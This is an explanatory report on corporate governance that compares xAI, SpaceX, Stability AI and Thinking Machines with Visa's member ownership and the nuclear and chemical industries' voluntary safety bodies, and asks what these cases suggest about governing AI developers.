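SpaceX is a controlled company and planned to use some of the exemptions from stock exchange rules available to such companies. It also incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies restrict shareholder proposals. To put a proposal to a vote at SpaceX, shareholders must have held 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Everyone except Musk holds less than 18% combined, so shareholders cannot formally propose an independent AI safety committee, for example, without soliciting Musk's vote.

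Suing is difficult too. Shareholders need 3% of the company to sue on its behalf, whereas shareholders of a listed Delaware PBC need at most $2 million of stock to enforce its balancing duty. The bylaws ban class actions and waive jury trials. Fortune reported in May that shareholder claims would go to compulsory arbitration. Under the June prospectus, they go first to a Texas business court, and to arbitration if another court refuses to send them to the Texas court. SpaceX warned investors that bringing a small claim could cost more than they would recover. It also acknowledged that some of these rules are untested and that courts may have to decide whether they are enforceable.

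A possible merger with Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, has placed one real limit on him. On October 20, 2026, he disclosed that Tesla and SpaceX had formed special committees of directors to study the merger. Because he has a conflict of interest, he cannot join their discussions, which he called an "odd kabuki dance", according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal*. The committees had not agreed on any terms by then. In late November the Financial Times named the five directors involved, according to Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. Barclays estimates that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk would own about 37% of the merged company and hold about 56% of its votes.

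The committees exist to get each company's shareholders a fair price, because Musk could not credibly negotiate with himself over trillions of dollars and shareholders have strong reasons to object to a bad deal. No comparable procedure applied when xAI dropped its public purpose. Its investors had not lost money, and the public had no say in the decision.

### Locks that the owner can open

xAI's benefit status hardly qualified as a mission lock, because the person it was supposed to bind could remove it. DeepMind's 2014 agreement was better. It was apparently a contract, and the founders could in principle have gone to court if Google broke it. But it did not oblige Google to grant the new legal structure they asked for later, and by then the people with the best claim to enforce it were working for Google.

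Secrecy weakened both arrangements. Outsiders could not campaign to save DeepMind's ethics board without knowing who sat on it, and nobody objected to xAI's amendment because almost nobody knew about it. OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, by contrast, was public for four months before the company reversed it, and the state attorneys general had the authority to sue.

A duty to give notice would have been a simple improvement. If Nevada had required xAI to announce the change three weeks in advance, as California now requires of the OpenAI Foundation for some decisions, Musk could still have gone ahead. But he would have had to explain why his own AI company was giving up its public purpose while he was suing OpenAI for doing the same, and OpenAI's lawyers would have used his explanation against him. Notice would have helped DeepMind less, because Google was openly refusing to give up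 control. DeepMind's founders needed a right that Google could not withdraw, and they could have insisted on one only before they sold the company.

There is no evidence that xAI behaved differently after it dropped its benefit status in May 2024, or that an independent DeepMind would have built safer models than Google DeepMind has. xAI's status probably did so little that losing it made almost no difference inside the company. The change hurt outsiders who took the label seriously, including the watchdog that was grading xAI's governance.

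## Leadership crises at Stability AI and Thinking Machines

Google and Musk prevailed at DeepMind and xAI because they controlled the votes, but voting control helped the founders of two smaller AI companies less. Emad Mostaque resigned in March 2024 as chief executive of Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, while he still held a majority of its votes. Mira Murati, who left OpenAI in 2024 to found Thinking Machines Lab, stayed in charge in January 2026 but lost her technology chief and several early colleagues.

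Both companies raised money from venture investors, and no charity or trust controlled either one. Thinking Machines is apparently a public benefit corporation, but that status plays no part in any account of its troubles. Neither dispute led to a trial like Musk's against OpenAI, so many of the details below come from unnamed sources in news reports.

### Stability AI's investors turn on its founder

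Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. By September 19, the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed had led a $101 million investment that valued Stability AI at $1 billion, about ten times its value a few weeks earlier. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) uses company documents and 20 interviews to reconstruct what followed.

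Coatue partner Sri Viswanath joined the board. By the end of January 2023 he was telling the company to hire a new chief executive, according to one unnamed person. The company tried and failed that year to raise more money, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion. In June, Forbes published allegations that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. Lightspeed then told management that the company's recent cash figures did not match what the firm had heard earlier.

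Coatue gave up its board seat on October 5, 2023, reportedly because Intel was investing in Stability AI and Coatue had a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. On October 24, Coatue wrote to Stability AI's leaders calling for Mostaque to resign and for the company to negotiate a sale. It also asked what the company paid Mostaque, his wife Zehra Qureshi and two other executives, and wanted non-executive directors to approve future bonuses.

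Mostaque answered that the board had always approved such payments. But according to a person directly involved, the board by then consisted of Mostaque, the same two executives and one outsider, the early investor Jim O'Shaughnessy. So Coatue was asking about the pay of three of the four directors.

Coatue could not remove Mostaque. He said he had a majority of the votes and that no mechanism existed to remove him. This is his own account, but Coatue probably would not have needed to write a letter if it could have dismissed him. Bloomberg (2024) reported that UK filings also listed him as owning at least 75% of the shares.

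### Two weeks of cash

Mostaque's voting power could not solve Stability AI's shortage of cash. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* summarises an internal forecast from October 2023 that Forbes obtained. The forecast put costs at $153 million, including $99 million for computing, against revenue of $11 million. Cash had fallen below $4 million.

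According to two unnamed people cited in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023), the company was spending about $8 million a month, so $4 million would have lasted two weeks. The forecast implies nearly $13 million a month, and the gap may reflect bills that the company was not paying. According to Data Center Dynamics, the same forecast showed Stability AI skipping a $7 million Amazon bill for August, on top of a $1 million shortfall for July, while it owed Google another $1 million.

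The accounts that the London company later filed support the general picture. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd*, a summary of the UK company register, implies that the company had about £3.3 million in the bank at the end of 2023.

Intel's money kept Stability AI going for longer, though reports differ on the amount. Bergen and Metz describe a loan of just under $50 million that can turn into shares, while Forbes put Intel's contribution at $20 million. At $8 million a month, the larger sum would have lasted about six months and the smaller one less than three.

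Stability AI announced Mostaque's resignation late on Friday, March 22, 2024. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that he also left the board and that two executives became interim co-chief executives. The next day he posted that his shares had a majority of the votes and "full board control". He wrote that he had decided to step down because "the concentration of power in AI is bad for us all". Dataconomy (2024) reproduces the post.

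A wish to spread power is unlikely to be the whole reason Mostaque left, since a majority holder with that aim could have appointed independent directors and stayed. He also told Mathews and Garfinkle that other people would be better at expanding a business, which seems closer to the truth. The best evidence that money decided the matter is that Coatue and Lightspeed, which had both lost patience with him, invested again three months later.

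### A new board of investors

On June 25, 2024, Stability AI (2024) named Prem Akkaraju, a former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. Sean Parker, an early president of Facebook, became executive chairman. Both were investing their own money. The company did not say how much it had raised. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024) attributes the usual figure of $80 million to an unnamed person.

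Complete Music Update (2024), citing The Information, reported that cloud providers and others agreed to forgive about $100 million of debt and $300 million of future obligations. If that is correct, they gave up about five times as much as the investors put in. They had little choice, since Stability AI could have paid them almost nothing if it had gone bankrupt.

Parker's and Akkaraju's law firm described the deal as one that would bring "new leadership and control" (Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024)). The board changed completely:

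| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
| After October 5, 2023 | Mostaque, Peter O'Donoghue and Scott Trowbridge (executives), O'Shaughnessy |
| June 2024 | Parker, Akkaraju, Dana Settle of the venture firm Greycroft, Colin Bryant of Coatue |
| August 2026 | Parker, Akkaraju, Settle, the film director James Cameron, Thomas Laffont of Coatue |

All of the 2026 directors are investors in the company or partners in firms that have invested in it. Coatue, which had no board seat when it demanded Mostaque's resignation, now has its co-founder on the board.

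In October 2024 the UK register stopped listing Mostaque as the London company's controller and listed its American parent, Stability AI, Inc., instead. Bloomberg reported this as Mostaque giving up his controlling shares. The register does not show who votes the parent's shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether one investor took his place or several share control.

The new owners seem to have steadied the business. In December 2024 Akkaraju said it had no more debt, according to *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing* (Hays, 2024). He must have meant debt in a narrow sense, because the London company's accounts for that month show liabilities of £65 million against assets of £23 million, though the liabilities could include money owed to its parent. In August 2026 Stability AI raised another $76 million from investors including three large music companies, bringing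 the total raised under Akkaraju to $232 million (Stability AI, 2026).

### Murati's extra votes

Thinking Machines began with far more money and an even more secure founder. In spring 2025, documents for potential investors gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one, The Information reported. On a board of five, she would have five votes and could outvote the other four directors combined. With such a vote at OpenAI in November 2023, Altman would have had six votes to his colleagues' five and could have blocked his dismissal if the rules let him vote on it.

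The founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary shares, according to the same outlet, as cited in Garfinkle (2025), *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*. Founders who owned just over 1% of the company could then outvote all other shareholders.

Investors disagreed about whether this was sensible. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures saw it as a remedy for the way investors can usually gain control of a board by collecting seats over several funding rounds. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures replied that a board exists to govern major decisions, such as when to sell the company, and that the other directors are redundant if one person always wins the vote.

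Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said an investor might accept the terms anyway because, if the company failed, a giant such as Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire the team, and the investors would get their money back. Thinking Machines closed its $2 billion round in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion.

The weakness in Butler's reasoning soon became apparent, because Murati's extra votes could block a sale of the company but could not stop employees from taking other jobs. Murati turned down a $1 billion offer for the company in mid-2025, and Meta then reportedly began recruiting its staff one by one (Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026)). A buyer that hires a startup's whole team usually has to satisfy the startup's investors, but a rival that hires individuals does not.

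### The departures of January 2026

On January 14, 2026, Murati posted that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its technology chief and a co-founder. Soumith Chintala, previously at Meta, replaced him. About an hour later Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that OpenAI had rehired Zoph, fellow co-founder Luke Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz. Simo wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks".

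The companies gave their staff different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati said Thinking Machines had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to an unnamed source cited by The Information. Simo wrote in a memo obtained by Wired that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that she had dismissed him two days later. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

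According to Gizmodo, people close to Thinking Machines also told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. No evidence for this seems to be public. Zoph gave no on-the-record response for *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The two companies' versions are partly compatible, since a chief executive might regard weeks of secret talks with a competitor as unethical and a new employer might not.

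By Thursday, there were reports that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, with Guy also going to OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta in late 2025.

Kahn and Goldman's main source on the causes, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees, said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Thinking Machines could offer shares that might one day be worth billions, but OpenAI could offer large cash salaries and shares that staff expected to sell sooner. The same person mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, though these had recently improved, and suspected Simo of trying to spoil a funding round that Thinking Machines was discussing at a $50 billion valuation. The suspicion about Simo is one unnamed person's guess about a competitor's motives, so it deserves little weight.

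### What followed in 2026

Murati raised new money within two months. In March, the chipmaker Nvidia made what it called a significant investment, without disclosing the sum, and Thinking Machines agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems (tportal's *Nvidia uložila u startup Mire Murati, morat će kupovati čipove od njih*, citing CNBC). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The deal eased the computing shortage that Kahn and Goldman list among the possible reasons researchers were leaving. It also made Nvidia both an investor and a crucial supplier, much as Microsoft was to OpenAI in 2023.

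By June, Meta had hired five of Thinking Machines' founding members, most recently Joshua Gross. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was still chief scientist. On July 15 the company released its first model, Inkling, with open weights that anyone can download and run (Wheatley (2026), in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*).

Reflecting on OpenAI's crisis at a conference in June, Murati said that "the structure of governance in decision-making should not hinge on one person". Observer reports that she called for checks and balances and said the need for them was part of the reason for her company's more open approach. Publishing a model spreads power over the technology, because outsiders can use it without her permission. But outsiders have no say in what the company builds next, and under the reported terms her fellow directors have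 none either if she disagrees with them.

### Cash, staff and votes

Mostaque and Murati had similar protection against their boards, but only Mostaque depended on money from people who wanted him gone. Investors who cannot outvote a founder can wait until the company needs more cash, then refuse to provide it. Stability AI reached that point about a year after its large funding round. Thinking Machines had raised roughly 20 times as much and, as far as outsiders know, was not short of cash in January 2026, so Murati's investors had no comparable opportunity.

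Staff losses hurt both companies. At Stability AI, they resulted partly from the company's other troubles. Former employees described a lack of strategy, and the core researchers behind Stable Diffusion resigned. Ed Newton-Rex, who led work on the company's audio model, left over a disagreement about copyright.

Departures were the main cause of the trouble at Thinking Machines, but the people who left don't seem to have demanded anything. OpenAI's staff in 2023 had a demand that the board could meet, whereas Murati's colleagues left a few at a time for two different competitors. She had no decision to reverse, and enough people stayed for the company to release a model six months later.

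The lack of a charity or trust mattered most at Stability AI. The dispute was about management and money, and once Mostaque had to give way, investors could take over the board directly, which OpenAI's investors could not do in 2023. Nobody at Stability AI had a duty to ask whether the new owners would handle the technology responsibly, and no state official supervised the sale. This may not matter much for a company that makes image and music software. At a developer of the most capable models, the same process could give control of those models to whoever was willing to fund the company.

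### New people, and perhaps new rules

Stability AI changed both its leaders and the people who controlled it, but it does not appear to have announced any new governance rules. The only specific reform anyone proposed was Coatue's demand that non-executive directors approve executives' bonuses, and the company has not said whether it adopted it. The investors may have secured board seats and vetoes in private contracts, as venture investors usually do. That would have returned Stability AI to the usual startup arrangement after a period in which its founder controlled the company.

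Thinking Machines replaced its technology chief, but there seems to be no public report that Murati's voting rights changed. She had no obvious reason to give them up after the departures, since no director or investor is known to have challenged her. Garfinkle suggests that founders have to re-earn such terms, because investors in later rounds will ask for more conventional ones if the company performs only moderately well. Nvidia could have asked for them when it invested in March 2026, but neither company has disclosed the terms of that investment.

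## Bank cards, 1966–1970: how Visa became a company owned by its members

Owners who control a company seldom hand that control to others, and Google refused to do so for DeepMind. But in 1970 Bank of America, then the largest bank in the United States, handed its national credit card system to a new company that it owned jointly with more than 200 other banks, many of them its competitors. The company, later renamed Visa, belonged to its members for 37 years, far longer than any AI developer's governance structure has lasted so far.

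### One card, many banks

Bank of America launched the BankAmericard in California in 1958. Banking law kept the bank from opening branches in other states, so from 1966 it licensed the card to banks elsewhere for $25,000 each plus a share of their card revenue. By 1968 the card had 254 licensed banks, 6 million cardholders and about $459 million in sales, according to *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007), a history based largely on interviews with Visa's early staff.

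Many purchases involved two banks, the one that had issued the card and the one that had signed up the shop. The shop's bank paid the shop at once and then had to collect from the issuing bank. Bank of America had set up no central clearing house, so the shop's bank claimed a lump sum through the ordinary cheque system and sent the paper sales slips separately by post. Once it had its money, it had little reason to send the slips quickly, and the issuing bank could not bill its customers until the slips arrived. Chuck Russell, later Visa's chief executive, remembered a warehouse-sized room full of slips that a bank could not settle.

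The delay also hid fraud. Ordinary shops could usually accept up to $50 without asking for approval, because a call to the bank took five to twenty minutes. Thieves stole new cards from the post and kept their purchases under the limit. The first slip took a week or more to reach the issuing bank, and in one week a thief who made ten $45 purchases a day could spend $3,150. If the shop had followed the rules, the issuing bank bore the loss.

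The banks also fought over fees. Shops paid their bank a percentage of each sale, and that bank was supposed to pass most of it on to the issuing bank, which was lending the customer the money. The shop's bank could base this payment on its average fee instead of the actual one, and nobody could check the average.

Bank of America could not fix any of these problems. Its contracts gave it no way to fine a licensee or to change the rules without renegotiating. It could cancel a licence, but many licensees dominated their local markets and kept large deposits with it, so cancelling would have done the bank too much harm. OpenAI's directors in 2023 also held a power that was too damaging to use.

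### Hock's committees

In October 1968 Bank of America called its licensees to a meeting in Columbus, Ohio, and sent none of its most senior people. By the second day the meeting had turned into a quarrel. The bank's representatives proposed a committee to look into the worst problems and chose Dee Hock, who ran the card programme at a Seattle bank, as one of its members. Hock persuaded the representatives to let the licensees examine every problem together. They had little reason to refuse, since the licensees' recommendations would not bind the bank.

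Hock divided the country into eight regions with four committees each. Hock (1995) writes in *The Chaordic Organization* that the committees found losses "in the hundreds of millions and accelerating", when everyone had assumed tens of millions. Stearns cites Federal Reserve studies that put losses on all bank cards, including rival networks' cards, at $12 million in 1967 and $115.5 million in 1970. Stearns also cites the journalist Joseph Nocera's claim that New York's banks alone lost more than $250 million in the late 1960s. Banks did not have to publish their losses, and those that did counted them differently. Hock's figure looks high next to the Federal Reserve's, but all the sources agree that losses were large and rising fast.

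Hock and three colleagues then spent a week in a hotel asking what kind of organisation they would create if nothing constrained them. Hock calls the hotel remote, but it was just across the bay from Bank of America's headquarters. They agreed on principles before they discussed structure, and turning them into a company took more than a year.

### The rules of the new company

National BankAmericard Inc. (NBI) came into being in June 1970 as a Delaware corporation with members and no shares. Its main rules were these:

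- Any bank that met the board's criteria had a right to join.
- A member could not sell or transfer its membership.
- Fees and votes both rose with a bank's card sales.
- The regions chose eight directors, the whole membership five and the smallest banks one. Hock, as president, had a seat but could not chair the board. A bank with more than 15% of all sales could also appoint a director.
- Changing the bylaws took 80% of the board.
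- Members promised to obey the rules "as they now exist or are hereafter modified".

The last rule fixed the worst flaw in the licences by letting NBI change the rules for every bank at once and penalise those that broke them. Because memberships could not be sold, the company was protected from the kind of takeover bid that pushes directors of ordinary companies toward profit.

Members still competed for customers and shops. Each bank decided who got a card and what interest to charge, and carried its own bad debts. Members shared the card's name and design, the operating rules, national advertising and, from 1973, a computer system for approving purchases. They also had to report their accounts, sales and overdue debts every quarter. NBI sent back comparisons, so a bank that was losing money could see that others were not, and it sent teams to help banks that asked. When two banks disagreed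 over a transaction, NBI's staff could arbitrate, with a final appeal to the board.

NBI also replaced the unverifiable fee with a fixed one. An NBI analyst's unfinished cost model suggested about 2.6% of each sale, but Hock thought that too high and chose 1.95%. The analyst suspected Hock preferred 1.95% to 2% because it looked carefully calculated. If a shop paid its bank the typical 3.5% on a $100 purchase, the bank now sent $1.95 to the card's issuer and kept $1.55.

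### Why Bank of America agreed

Hock recalled that at first none of the licensees expected Bank of America to give way, and Ken Larkin, who ran the bank's card business, was discouraging when he heard the plan. But the licensees could start their own network without the bank, or join Interbank, the rival association that later became Mastercard. Either move would have left the bank with a card that worked mainly in California. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2017), the bank was earning strong fees but had reached the limits of what its system could do.

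Bank of America was also giving up less than it seemed. Hock put its royalty at a quarter of a percent or more of the licensees' revenue. Even if "revenue" meant all card sales, a quarter of a percent came to only about $1 million on the 1968 figures. Hock argued that a member's share of a much larger system would be worth more, and he was right.

Bank of America gave up its power gradually. It received five extra seats on the board and lost one each year until only Larkin remained. If those seats came on top of the 15 regular ones, its directors could have blocked any change to the bylaws for two years, because the other 15 votes, 75% of the board in the first year and 79% in the second, would have fallen short of the required majority. The bank also kept the trademark. In the mid-1970s it agreed to transfer the card's blue, white and gold design without payment if 95% of the members, with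 95% of the sales, adopted a new name by 1979. Its own sales exceeded 5% of the total, so it could have stopped the transfer by keeping the old name. NBI became Visa in 1977.

The licensees' leverage over Bank of America is the hardest part of the story to copy. They could leave together and had somewhere to go, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 but DeepMind's founders did not. The law also barred Bank of America from building a national network alone, so it needed other banks. An AI developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars and sell its models everywhere does not need its rivals in that way.

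### Where Hock's account and the history differ

The two accounts agree on the dates, the collapse of the licensing scheme and the main rules. They differ most on who held power. One of Hock's principles was that no individual or institution should be able to dominate decisions. Several people who worked with him told Stearns that Visa was in essence a dictatorship under Hock for its first decade. Russell said Hock had deliberately split the big banks' power so that management could run the company. Russell did the same after succeeding him, and wanted a board of at least 25 "because they'll never accomplish anything".

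Hock also presents the design as one that no existing organisation could have supplied, but Stearns notes that Interbank had adopted many of the same principles, perhaps for more practical reasons. According to Russell, NBI copied its first operating rules almost word for word from Interbank's.

Accounts of Hock's departure differ too. In *One From Many*, Hock writes that he left in 1984 because an inner voice had long told him to give up business. Stearns reports that the directors had lost patience with Hock's spending, including lavish new offices they had never approved. Hock threatened to resign, which had worked before, but this time the chairman of the US board accepted. Stearns has this second-hand, and his sources disagree about where the meeting took place. According to Visa's official history, Hock chose to leave and the chairman pleaded with him to stay, but Stearns concludes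 that the board forced him out.

Hock's dismissal was permanent, unlike Altman's. His directors came from the banks that paid Visa's bills, so no outside investor or supplier was in a position to demand his return. The directors also had a willing successor in Russell, who had worked with Hock almost from the start.

Stearns is a better source than Hock on how Visa worked, but he is not fully independent of Hock. His account of the week in the hotel comes mostly from Hock's memoir, and most of his interviewees were former colleagues of Hock's, some of whom may have held grudges.

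### Shops without votes

The structure's eventual undoing began with the exclusion of shops. Hock says he wanted shops to be members too, but the banks refused because they worried about the fees that shops paid them. The banks therefore agreed among themselves on a charge that shops largely bore. Visa argued that any payment system shared by several banks needed such a fee to balance the costs on each side, but many shops called it price-fixing.

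In 1971 Visa banned its card-issuing members from joining a rival network, and Worthen Bank of Arkansas brought an antitrust suit. The settlement left the ban's fate to the US Department of Justice, which declined to say whether the ban was legal. Visa dropped it in 1976, and within six months most banks belonged to both networks. Hock complained in 1979 that some banks, as joint owners of both networks, now criticised whichever one innovated instead of pressing the other to catch up. In 1998 the department sued Visa and MasterCard, partly over their common ownership, and lost on that point.

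Visa announced in October 2006 that it would become an ordinary company with shares. CU Times' *Visa unveils plans to restructure go public* (2006) noted that Visa did not explain why it had changed course. One analyst pointed to MasterCard's successful stock market listing, and others to the many lawsuits from retailers, for which Visa would need cash. Visa's *Request for Member Approval* (2007) gave members a longer list of reasons, including faster decisions, access to capital and a common approach to legal problems.

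Retailers suing Visa and its banks alleged in their *Second Supplemental Class Action Complaint* (2009) that the banks turned Visa into a single company so that it could keep setting the fee out of reach of antitrust law. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors, but a single company that sets its own prices is not agreeing with anybody. The retailers had an interest in portraying the banks' motives as badly as possible, but Visa's own documents support part of their claim. The agreement under which its US members would share the cost of lawsuits required Visa to try to list its shares within 120 days of restructuring. Digital Transactions reported that some of the money from the listing would go into a litigation fund.

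The members approved the plan, and Visa completed the restructuring in October 2007 (Visa, 2007). Each member's stake became shares, and U.S. members received shares in proportion to their existing stakes. Ten of the new board's 18 directors were independent, and only seven represented the regions. The European banks initially kept their own member-owned association. In March 2008 Visa sold shares to the public and expected to receive about $19.1 billion after costs.

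The old rules had stopped any one bank from selling its membership, but the banks could still agree to turn all the memberships into shares at once, and they stood to profit from doing so. By then the members were also becoming less equal in practice. insideARM wrote that several very large banks generally controlled the organisation, although some 14,000 members had a vote.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

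When one bank was careless with slips or stolen cards, another bank lost money and found out within weeks, so every member had a reason to want strict rules and to report those who broke them. But the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall mostly on outsiders. The industry safety bodies that nuclear and chemical companies founded after disasters are a closer comparison for AI, because those accidents threatened the public.

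Cooperation also made the banks richer. A card is worth more to everyone if more shops accept it, and a bank that stayed out could not use the network. AI developers that agreed to test their models for longer, by contrast, would lose time and sales, and a developer that stayed out could take their customers. Developers would need a reason other than profit to join a similar body, or governments would have to make them join.

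Even a willing group of AI developers might run into antitrust law, as Visa did. By agreeing to slow down together, they would be competitors limiting what they sell, and they would probably want a government's permission first.

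## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and chemicals after Bhopal

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. That October a presidential commission called for stricter regulation and told the nuclear industry that it must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". By December the electricity companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, although no law required them to.

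The companies feared that a second accident anywhere would close all their plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The Price–Anderson Act also gave them a financial stake in each other's safety. It limits what an operator must pay after an accident, and requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage exceeds the plant's insurance. The nuclear power blogger Jack Devanney argues that the industry realised only after Three Mile Island that its members were insuring each other.

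### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO is a nonprofit without shares, and its members elect the directors every year. In 2007, all 14 directors were chief executives or presidents of member companies, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). A council of outsiders can only advise them. INPO therefore depends on the companies it oversees, much as Visa depended on its member banks. As of 2007, every company that built or operated a commercial reactor in the United States had been a member continuously.

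The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its *Changing Business as Usual* describes INPO's inspections at the time, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO sent about 20 people to each site every two years. A third were full-time inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other companies who joined for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and one or two weeks writing and reviewing the report.

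Borrowed inspectors know where operators cut corners, and they take what they learn back to their own plants. INPO also matches industry pay for its own staff, which government agencies usually cannot do. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about $1.5 million per site, and members paid in proportion to the number of reactors they owned.

### Grades, insurance and the regulator

INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 after every inspection. When the commission looked, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40–50% had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s.

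Once a year the president of INPO gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must then explain it to the others. At dinner, in front of the other guests, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". It often leads to practical help, because the other companies can lend the weak plant staff.

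Members must keep the grades and reports confidential, so INPO does not tell people who live beside a plant that it received a 4. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades fairly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, has asked whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

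INPO can go over a plant manager's head to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and as a last step can suspend the company's membership. By 2007 it had never needed to suspend a member. A suspended company would have trouble getting insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plant owners own jointly, charges less for plants with better INPO grades. Any owner that leaves INPO must show the insurer how it will get equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would probably discuss cancelling its cover. No owner had left when the commission reported.

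The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Plants are also encouraged to let NRC staff read their INPO reports on site. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Executives knew the NRC could close a plant, so it did not need to act often.

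### Peach Bottom

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the response of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, inadequate. It scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters setting out its concerns. Prompted by these concerns, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987.

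Philadelphia Electric then submitted a plan for restarting the plant. An industry panel convened by INPO called the plan seriously flawed, and INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Competitors rarely force out another company's executives over safety, and the case gave INPO a reputation for having "a great deal of clout".

INPO knew about the problems for more than two years before the plant closed, but its letters and peer pressure did not fix them. Philadelphia Electric gave way only after the NRC had shut the plant down and cut off its earnings. INPO supplied the evidence and later the industry's judgment of the managers, but the government had the power to close the plant.

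### How much of the record belongs to INPO

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. These are INPO's own figures. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission slightly different ones in 2010, with seven shutdowns a year at the start and a sixfold fall in radiation exposure.

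It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Owners had a strong commercial motive too, because a reactor running at 91% of capacity sells 44% more electricity than the same reactor at 63%. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gave "the bulk of the credit" to the companies' own teams and named INPO as one of several organisations that had helped.

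*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about what the plants would have done without INPO. Some results are easier to attribute to INPO. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had resolved specific safety problems.

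No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weak evidence that the plants are safe. About 100 reactors have run for some 45 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years. Even if the average risk were one meltdown per 4,500 reactor-years, the country would have had a 37% chance of avoiding one. Near misses are more informative. In 2002 workers found that corrosion had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO, which had been inspecting American plants for two decades, partly blamed the plant's safety culture. It then recommended changes to every plant in the country, and all of them adopted its recommendations.

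INPO probably deserves a good deal of credit for how quickly and evenly the industry improved, because it made weak plants copy strong ones. The evidence does not show that it could have done this without the NRC.

Camacho found that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new types of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year, and some thought it was too early to commit. Most new developers have never run a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that come with fewer shutdowns. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified a plan for fewer government inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the NRC inspects less, it will be relying on a voluntary body that has so far worked with the NRC's backing.

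### The chemical industry's voluntary codes

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched the Responsible Care programme the next year, but the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted it only in October 1989. Its members were worried about their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programmes, notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or regards as inherently unsafe.

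The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices, including some on pollution prevention, process safety, emergency planning and dealings with neighbours. The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no targets for results. A company had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but could choose how much to reduce them and how, whether by redesigning a production line or just by using less paper in its offices.

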